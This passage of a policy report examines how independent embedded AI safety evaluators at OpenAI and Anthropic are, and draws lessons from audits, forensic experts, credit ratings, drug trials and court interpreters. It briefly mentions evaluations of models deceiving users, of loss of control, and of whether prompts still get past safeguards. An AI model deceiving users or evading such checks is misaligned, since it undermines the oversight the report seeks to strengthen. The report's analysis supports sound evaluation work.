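OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo simply because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI can still withhold information on broad grounds, and an evaluator who has not seen a document may struggle to judge whether the stated reason is genuine.

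The rules on conversations are more unusual. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo cannot publish information from that conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and mistakes, but it can also let OpenAI prevent them from learning what the engineer said.

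METR got less access at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In the first phase of its OpenAI assessment, it would study only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could set its own priorities within the agreed limits, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had the same conflict policy and refused company money in both cases, so the difference in access mainly reflects what each developer would allow.

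Goodfire's role was closer to a contractor's. Its findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving their models, though it also planned to publish some of what it learned. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which gives Goodfire an interest in keeping OpenAI's good opinion.

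Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI answered that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

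Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objected that OpenAI could, in many cases, approve each member of an evaluation team. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, a conflict of interest that the magazine disclosed. Mowshowitz was more favourable, welcoming a voluntary programme with credible partners but agreeing that it fell short of employee-like access. Transluce itself had said that its access was not employee-like.

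### Apollo's complaint in December

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI first planned to give. Chen was disappointed by what looked to him like an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

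Neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could not judge how restrictive the terms were in practice. Nightingale's researchers thought the access was insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

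An inconclusive report would leave the public without an answer, although OpenAI could still say that it had hosted an independent assessment. Apollo's right to describe the assessment's limits would make it harder for OpenAI to present the report as a clean result. The dispute is also evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on. Apollo generally charges for its work and needed OpenAI's consent for wider access, yet its head of research criticised OpenAI publicly during the negotiations. However, Meinke's complaint was about the terms, and Apollo had not yet published any findings. An evaluator may feel freer to demand better access than to publish a conclusion that could stop a product launch.

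### Do evaluators and developers think alike?

In September 2026 Bogen and co-authors at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, argued that evaluators and developers' staff share the same outlook. David Sacks's narrower criticism of METR concerned its links to Anthropic through the AI safety movement. This criticism can apply even to an evaluator that accepts no payments.

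The choice of subjects partly supports the argument. METR and Apollo concentrate on the risk that people will lose control of advanced AI. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on how well its models follow human intentions and on the safeguards around those models. These risks are serious, and the Hugging Face incident made them urgent, but specialists in privacy, discrimination or labour might have begun with different questions. If everyone involved agrees on which dangers matter most, an evaluation can be rigorous and still leave out harms that other people consider important.

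It is much less clear that a shared outlook makes evaluators lenient. METR's November report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development led to calls for new regulation, which suggests METR was not lenient. But the report does not refute the argument, because people who share Anthropic's fears about rapid AI progress might be especially willing to publish alarming evidence of it. To tell whether the report reflects independence or a shared outlook, evaluators with a different outlook would have to examine the same material and see whether they reached the same conclusions.

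Robin Bloomfield told NPR that expert evaluators will probably have crossed paths with company staff. This is the usual reply to concerns about such ties, but it does not show that all evaluators need the same background. Bloomfield's experience includes nuclear safety, where people know a great deal about judging an operator's safety claims. An experienced safety assessor could work alongside AI researchers without having spent years in the same circles.

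Recruiting more widely can also bring in new conflicts. Accenture is further from the AI safety movement than METR but has far closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has technical expertise and was recently the victim of an AI incident. Clubic reports that Hugging Face now belongs to Nvidia, which makes its own models, so if Hugging Face became an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, one developer's subsidiary would be inspecting another developer.

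## How much do such ties change findings in fields where this has been measured?

Economists and psychologists have measured how ties to a client affect the findings of pollution auditors, forensic psychologists, credit-rating agencies, drug researchers and factory inspectors. In each field, findings tended to favour whoever hired or paid the expert, though the size of the effect varied widely and some studies found none.

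### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The plants, the auditors and the regulator all considered the audit reports unreliable, even though the rules included strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for the average audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings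 they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
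- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees whatever the report said, enough to cover the average audit and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
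- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had some of these plants back-checked too, to compare the auditors' readings with actual pollution under both systems. The table shows the results for dust from boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

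| Dust readings just below the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

A reading just below the limit lets a plant pass without seeming suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The auditors' dust readings still differed from the back-checks, which shows that some false reporting continued.

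In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms joining the reformed system.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings). Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties, including losing their electricity. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The difference in average pollution was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard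 deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The evidence that the auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

### Why the trial cannot separate its parts

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms at once, and there were too few plants to test each reform separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Their average fee also nearly doubled, which could have made them more afraid of losing the work.

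Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency in finding their next client. And if the fixed fee were too low to pay for the measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip them.

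Two comparisons give some clues about the effects of individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check at one of them. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time.

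### Experts hired by opposing sides

An experiment on forensic experts came closer to isolating the effect of knowing who the client is. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

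According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training and then met for about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who pretended to represent one side. The main files came from three real cases. Only four experts guessed that the job was fake.

The experts scored each offender with two widely used tools: the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, which estimates the risk of further sexual offences. On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. The researchers then compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as if the two had met in court. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

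The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* notes that the difference was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

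Both groups earned the same fee, so a difference in pay cannot explain the result. The groups differed in whom they thought they were helping and in what the lawyer had told them. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both.

A side may also attract experts who already agree with it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would accept work from the defence but not the prosecution, and they were more opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Another 42 refused all such cases. The survey measured willingness to take a case, not the resulting reports, but it shows the kind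 of filtering that can skew a pool of raters or auditors. An expert chosen for a sympathetic outlook could move further towards the client's position after being hired.

Other experiments have found weaker effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people trained in credibility assessment a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Some thought they were working for the defence, some for lawyers supporting the prosecution and some for the court. The three groups' final ratings of the child's statement did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those on the prosecution's side. Half of the participants used a structured method that compared every piece of evidence with several rival explanations, but this made no significant difference to the slant.

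These participants worked online for a voucher worth €5 or €7, and more than half were students, so they may have felt less attached to the client than Murrie's experts did. The evidence could matter too, since blatant flaws leave both sides less room to disagree. An experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that experts are more likely to side with their client when the flaws in the evidence are not blatant.

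### Bias without dishonesty

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that they were inventing readings, whereas Murrie's experts probably thought they were being fair. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, explain how financial auditors can also become biased while believing they are fair, through what they call "moral seduction". An auditor who hopes to keep a client usually accepts a convenient explanation a little too easily and looks less hard for evidence against it, rather than making one decision to lie. Once they have approved a doubtful figure, objecting to a similar one the next year means admitting their own mistake.

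If this account is right, the threat of punishment has a limited effect, because people do not expect to be punished for a judgment they believe is honest. Some of the same researchers had argued earlier that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues present their experiment as a test of whether the effect of such ties persists when incentives change. The Gujarat auditors' reports improved greatly, so their bias could be reduced. However, stopping people from making up a dust reading is easier than correcting a bias they do not notice, and the Gujarat experiment provides little evidence on how to correct unnoticed bias.

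Experts are poor at noticing this bias in themselves. After Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores, the participants still thought other people were the problem. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced colleagues. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, a review of work on forensic assessment, also describes surveys in which evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and thought willpower and introspection could correct it. If AI evaluators had to withdraw only when they felt unable to be objective, many biased evaluators would therefore stay.

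### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap to study what happens when the payer changes, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

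While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, enough to reduce the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save the typical issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were responsible.

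A higher rating can be just as accurate as a lower one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) also examined the two agencies' switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. The paper argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more private information. By this account, S&P's ratings rose at least partly because it had learned more about the companies. Payment could also have made the agency both better informed and more lenient.

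AI evaluators face a similar trade-off between independence and access. Bond ratings can at least be checked against whether the borrower eventually repays or defaults.

According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities, which contributed to the financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the team that monitored ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Accuracy can therefore differ within a firm when one team is closer to the customers.

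Making investors pay for ratings does not remove the problem either. In the experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings were biased towards what suited their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. The same could happen in AI if an insurer or a large customer paid for an assessment, since either would have its own interest in the result.

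### Drug trials and the results that nobody publishes

Medicine has the most evidence on sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that a drug or device worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions.

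The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of method, and they were more likely to report adequate blinding, which means hiding from patients or researchers who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so a reader who checked only the method could miss the bias.

Not every study finds this pattern. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found an association with positive results and six did not.

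These comparisons also don't prove that sponsorship changes the findings, because companies might pay to test better drugs or compare them with weaker ones. Oostrom (2024) found in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* that they do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by its maker, Wyeth, but in one of the three trials with other funding.

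Across the whole dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was a sponsor. The doses, the length of the trials and the patients' characteristics did not explain the difference. Most of it arose because companies were more likely to publish the trials in which their own drug did well. The gap was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits changed around the same time.

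Sponsorship can mislead the public even if every researcher measures accurately. Suppose a developer commissions five equally good teams to score a model's safety, and their scores differ only by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve and the developer publishes only the highest, the published score will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average. Checking the published report would reveal nothing wrong, because the bias comes from withholding the other four. A public record of every evaluation, made before testing begins, would at least let readers see that some results were missing.

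### Factory inspectors and auditor rotation

Large brands use inspectors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Inspectors also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

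Nobody assigned these inspectors at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the results. The study is therefore better evidence that payment and familiarity matter in ordinary practice than of how much they matter. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research, also reports that inspectors with more training in auditing found more violations, but those with higher educational qualifications did not find significantly more. Replacing a well-trained inspector with an unconnected but untrained one could therefore make an audit less thorough.

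The same summary cites the results on repeat visits as support for rotating auditors, so that they do not grow too close to a client. But evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotation alone is not enough, because auditors there were falsely passing more than a quarter of readings when its three-year limit was already in force. An auditor who has to leave one plant still needs work from the next, and a reputation for leniency can help to win it.

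Rotation also has a drawback, since a new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that complex work, such as auditing a company's accounts, may call for assignments longer than a year. An embedded AI evaluator could spend weeks learning a developer's internal systems before finding anything useful.

### Disclosure

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount the advice, but it can also change the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, others when it was high.

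Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested higher values. They exaggerated even more when they knew the participant would learn about their incentive. Participants discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

Two likely reasons for the extra exaggeration are that advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and that they exaggerate to offset the skepticism they expect. The game was simpler than professional work. The advisers had no reputation to protect and no colleagues checking their advice, so an evaluator who publishes a detailed report under their own name might behave differently.

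Oostrom notes some evidence that doctors discount company-funded trials. But research on how trial results affect actual prescriptions has not taken funding into account, so nobody knows whether doctors discount these trials by the right amount. Oostrom roughly estimates that, if doctors are not already discounting them properly, doing so would be associated with 8% to 18% fewer prescriptions of the drugs studied.

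Readers of AI evaluations, such as METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI, have even less information with which to correct for a disclosed conflict. Disclosure still helps anyone deciding whether to seek a second opinion, but it is a poor substitute for removing a tie that could easily have been avoided.

### The restraint of reputation

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, cites Jiang and colleagues among those who found that the source of payment affects ratings. It also sets out the opposing argument that no single fee is worth losing investors' confidence, which gives an auditor that depends on public trust a reason to be honest even when a client is paying.

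Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this was not enough to make the average audit reliable. They expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, because those auditors have more to lose, though they point out that recent US history does not support relying on it without a regulator.

Reputation also works only if people eventually discover mistakes. Investors find out when a highly rated bond defaults. If an AI evaluator wrongly judges a model safe, the developer might replace the model before anyone encounters the danger, and the evaluator would keep its reputation. An evaluator that correctly warns of a danger may look alarmist if the developer fixes it in time.

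### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have many of the same ties to the companies they assess. Murrie's results suggest that paying evaluators from a shared fund would not remove every source of bias if the developer still gave them their first account of the case.

The biggest difference from Gujarat is that questions about AI often have no settled correct answer. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the dust and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI findings are almost as easy to check, such as whether a particular prompt still gets past a safeguard. But no instrument can measure whether a developer has enough evidence that a model will not deceive its users, and two honest teams could read the same records and disagree. In those cases, a back-check measures agreement rather than accuracy, and paying evaluators for matching it would have the same drawback as paying raters to agree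 with each other. Such questions also leave an evaluator the most room to favour the client.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in other high-risk industries. They treated uncertainty about risks and the cost of verifying claims as reasons to give auditors' independence more weight. In their cases, public bodies tended to be more involved in audits where these problems were greater. The comparison describes how governments divide auditing between public and private bodies, but does not measure which arrangement produces the most accurate audits.

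AI systems also change faster than factories. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions tested. A back-check ten days later could differ from the first evaluation only because the developer had updated the model. To make a fair comparison, the developer would have to preserve the original version and the instructions and tools the first team used.

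Random checks work better when there are many items to sample. If each item has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified ten unrelated readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. An evaluator that publishes two large reports a year would have only a 36% chance of having either checked. Back-checkers could partly solve this by sampling within each report, for example by having another team score some of the same transcripts without seeing the first scores.

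Random assignment would also be harder because very few organisations can test an unreleased model for biological risks, whereas dozens of firms could do the audits in Gujarat. Finally, the Gujarat plants had reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator could shut them down. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad finding might respond to more truthful evaluators by inviting fewer of them.

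## What can be learned from the independence of interpreters in other investigations?

An investigator who does not speak a witness's language has to trust an interpreter. Suppose a labour inspector asks a factory worker whether she can leave her job. The worker answers that the manager has her passport, but the interpreter, who works for the manager, says "Yes, after a month's notice." The inspector writes this down in good faith. Another inspector who read the notes would find nothing wrong, because they contain only the interpreter's version of her answer.

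Readers of an AI evaluation depend on raters and red-teamers in much the same way. They may read that 94% of a model's answers were rated safe without seeing the answers or the instructions, or knowing who the raters were. If the raters had a reason to pass doubtful answers, readers could not tell from the figure.

Courts and human rights investigators have long dealt with this problem. Their cases show how ordinary safeguards fail, but they cannot show how often an interpreter's ties slant the interpretation, as the Gujarat experiment could for pollution audits.

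### The interpreter at Guantánamo

On 9 February 2015, Ramzi bin al-Shibh, one of five men accused of conspiring in the attacks of 11 September 2001, told a military judge at Guantánamo Bay that he could not trust the interpreter sitting beside him. He said he knew the man from one of the secret prisons where the CIA had held him. Some other defendants recognised the interpreter too. Rosenberg (2019) reported in *The Strange Case of the C.I.A. Interpreter and the 9/11 Trial* that people with knowledge of the case confirmed the claim and said the interpreter had lied about his CIA work when defence lawyers interviewed him.

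The defence had several protections that a conflict-of-interest policy might recommend. According to the Miami Herald's *Guantánamo hearing halted by supposed CIA 'black site' worker*, two contractors paid by the Pentagon supplied the interpreters. The office that ran the court gave the defence a list of qualified people, and defence teams could object to a choice. The man in court was standing in for the interpreter bin al-Shibh's team had chosen, who was still waiting for a security clearance. The stand-in had worked for years with other defence teams at Guantánamo.

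None of these protections exposed the tie. The lawyers knew nothing of the man's past, so they had no reason to object to him, and their interview relied on his honesty. A security clearance establishes whether the government can trust someone with secrets, which doesn't show whether a defendant can trust them. Similarly, vetting a red-teamer for work on biological weapons can establish that they will keep a dangerous finding secret without revealing that they have a stake in the result.

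Bin al-Shibh discovered the tie only because he had met the interpreter before. The public never meets the people who rate AI systems, so someone would have to look for their ties in employment and payment records.

Neither Rosenberg nor the Miami Herald reported that the interpreter had mistranslated anything. The tie alone derailed a week of hearings, and more than four years later lawyers were still arguing about how they could question him. Even an innocent mistake in assigning an interpreter could look like spying to the defence, because the FBI had already recruited a member of a defence team as an informant and listening devices had been found in rooms meant for confidential meetings with lawyers.

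### Government translators in Xinjiang

The *Xinjiang Supply Chain Business Advisory* (2021), issued by the State Department and five other US agencies, warned companies not to rely on factory audits in Xinjiang. The United States accuses the Chinese government of forcing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in the region to work, which China denies. According to the advisory, auditors there "may be required to use a government translator who conveys misinformation" or one who does not speak the workers' first language.

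The government accused of organising the forced labour could then control what the auditor hears about it. The advisory describes a risk but cites no specific false translation, and it comes from a government with many other disputes with China. But the conflict of interest exists even if every translator is honest. A developer has a similar conflict when it hires the raters for its own safety test and writes their instructions.

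An independent interpreter would not be enough to make these audits reliable. The U.S. State Department also warned that workers under constant surveillance are afraid to share accurate information, and an interpreter could accurately translate a frightened worker's assurance that everything is fine. In the same way, independent raters can score answers accurately and still produce a misleading result if the developer has already removed the worst ones.

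An audit firm may have ties of its own. The Jamestown Foundation found in *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagens Controversial Factory in Xinjiang* that Liangma Law, the firm contracted for the audit, had ties to the Chinese Communist Party and no discernible experience of such work. Clive Greenwood, who joined the firm shortly before the audit to take part in it, had publicly called audits under the SA8000 standard worthless in China. The published material suggested that this audit had applied the same standard.

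Language can also determine whom an auditor hears from. The Outlaw Ocean's *Can Social Audits Work in China?* describes an auditor who did not speak Korean and so could not interview North Korean workers in their own language. An audit can be accurate about everyone interviewed and still miss the people at greatest risk. Similarly, a safety test can miss harms to Kiswahili speakers if the developer offers its model in Kenya but none of the red-teamers speaks Kiswahili.

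### The intermediaries in the Lubanga case

In March 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) reached its first verdict, convicting Thomas Lubanga, the former leader of a Congolese militia, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. But the judges found nearly all the alleged former child soldiers who testified for the prosecution unreliable, and suspected that some of the people who had put these witnesses in touch with investigators had encouraged them to lie.

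These people, known as intermediaries, found witnesses and arranged meetings. They influenced whom the investigators met, so they resembled an annotation vendor more than an interpreter. According to Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice's *Lubanga Judgment* (2012), the prosecution needed them because armed groups were still active around the town of Bunia, people there assumed that any foreigner worked for the court, and the investigators had no working field office until 2006. Local activists could talk to villagers without attracting attention. Seven intermediaries contacted about half of the prosecution's witnesses.

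The judges had serious doubts about three of the seven. One of them, Intermediary 316, also worked for the intelligence services of the Congolese government, which had referred the situation to the court. According to the judgment (ICC, 2012), prosecutors knew about this job, which he had disclosed on his CV, but still had him introduce witnesses and help arrange their interviews. The judges accepted that someone in his position could provide information, but objected to his doing this work with witnesses.

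One witness testified that Intermediary 316 had gone over false answers with him before every interview and met him again in the evening to prepare for the next day. The investigator found what he said in the interviews hard to follow, but did not suspect coaching. The judges were cautious about the witness because he admitted lying for money, but they believed his testimony about the coaching because other evidence supported it. If an investigator can spend days with a coached witness without realising it, a reader who sees only a table of ratings is unlikely to notice a similar problem.

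Investigators also relied on an intermediary when they tried to check the witnesses' ages. They avoided the children's schools and families because a visit could have exposed a witness to abduction. Instead, they asked Intermediary 143 about school registers, and he requested birth certificates on behalf of some families. But he had introduced five of the alleged child soldiers whom the judges later found unreliable. An annotation vendor that both recruits raters and certifies the quality of their work has the same conflict of interest.

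A simpler check, comparing names against a list, might have raised the alarm. The prosecution gave Intermediary 321 a list of children to invite, but eight of the 11 whom an investigator met in 2007 were not on the original list. A developer could likewise compare the experts it approved with the people who submitted ratings, which might expose rented accounts.

The judges distinguished suspicion from proof. They saw "a risk" that Intermediary 143 had encouraged false evidence, "a real possibility" that Intermediary 321 had, and "strong reasons to believe" that Intermediary 316 had persuaded witnesses to lie. They found insufficient evidence against another intermediary, although he had dealt with many of the witnesses they rejected. Similarly, a cluster of strange ratings from one vendor would justify an inquiry but would not prove that the vendor caused them.

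Secrecy made the intermediaries harder to investigate. In July 2010 the judges halted the trial for three months because the prosecution would not immediately reveal Intermediary 143's identity to the defence. The prosecutors had reason to worry about people's safety. Vendors can also have good reasons to keep raters' names private, but they could share them in confidence with an outside checker.

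Lubanga's conviction did not depend on the rejected witnesses. Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice suggests that the shortage of credible testimony may have led the judges to rely more on videos and documents. An AI developer that found a conflict of interest among its raters would also need other evidence, such as records of what the model did in ordinary use.

### Interpreters from an applicant's own community

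Some asylum seekers are more comfortable with an interpreter from the community they fled, but others worry that whatever they say will get back to people they know, according to the trade magazine Community Care.

This worry can be especially serious for gay, bisexual and transgender applicants. Crezee, Monzó-Nebot and colleagues explain that these applicants have to prove an identity that is often criminalized or stigmatized in their home country, and that officials rely heavily on judging whether they are credible. An applicant who fears gossip may leave out a relationship that is central to the claim. If they mention it later through a different interpreter, the official may suspect they made it up.

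Even if the interpreter in this example translates every word correctly, the tie affects the evidence, because the applicant says less, and checking the translation later cannot recover what they left out.

Raters who fear losing work may hold back in the same way, and so may frightened employees, like the OpenAI staff Mikita Balesni described. Even an evaluator with no ties to the company would hear less from them.

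### What the rules for interpreters require

The *Istanbul Protocol*, a manual on investigating torture that the United Nations revised in 2022, describes the interpreter as a "gatekeeper" for information passing in both directions. Ideally, the interpreter is a vetted, professionally trained member of the investigating team. They should translate exactly what people say, without adding anything. Investigators may sometimes have to use the interviewee's relatives or members of their cultural group, but the manual calls this "not ideal" and says that children should not interpret for their parents in interviews about torture.

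US federal courts require interpreters to swear or affirm that they will translate truthfully, and the judiciary's professional standards require them to disclose conflicts of interest. Physicians for Human Rights' *Working with interpreters* notes that most professional interpreters have their own code of ethics. Investigators should tell interpreters without a code that everything in the interview is confidential. An oath makes clear what the interpreter promised and can make it easier to punish a lie, but it will not stop someone who is determined to lie.

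In refugees.dk's *Interpretation in asylum cases*, a source called Z recommends that the Danish authorities record every asylum interview and keep the recording with the written summary. Z expects interpreters and officials to take more care if they know they are being recorded. Another interpreter could later use the recording to prove a misunderstanding. In some court cases, each side can bring a second interpreter who listens to the first and challenges mistakes immediately.

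The table shows how these safeguards could apply to AI.

| Safeguard | For interpreters | For raters and red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Check for ties | Ask about past employers, relatives and political links, then check the answers | Ask about employers, shares and recent projects, then compare the answers with vendors' records |
| Right to object | The witness or their lawyer can refuse an interpreter | Rival developers or an outside body can challenge the choice of raters before a comparison |
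| Oath | The interpreter promises to translate truthfully | Raters sign a declaration of their ties and promise not to let a chatbot choose their ratings |
| Recording | The investigator keeps the original speech | The evaluator keeps the prompts, answers, instructions and individual ratings |
| Second interpreter | Someone unconnected checks the translation | Different people repeat a sample of the work |
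| Limits on relatives and officials | Investigators use them only when they have no alternative | Developers' staff and the raters who produced training data stay out of final tests |

The right to object is harder to transfer to AI evaluation than the others. A witness sits beside the interpreter and may know enough of the investigator's language to notice a mistake, but the people who will use an AI system never see its raters. If several models are being ranked, a competitor could object on its own behalf. When a developer tests only its own model, an outside body would have to represent the users.

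Other parts of the *Istanbul Protocol* could help raters speak freely. If detainees are very afraid of reprisals, the manual suggests interviewing everyone in the place of detention, so that nobody stands out. An outside evaluator could ask every rater on a project about the instructions, not just those who had complained. The vendor would then find it harder to work out who had criticised the client.

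If a doctor's government job may have influenced an examination for signs of torture, the United Nations manual tells investigators to arrange a second examination by an independent professional. The manual also warns that repeated interviews can distress victims and produce inconsistencies. An evaluator, however, can repeat a test of an AI model without distressing a witness.

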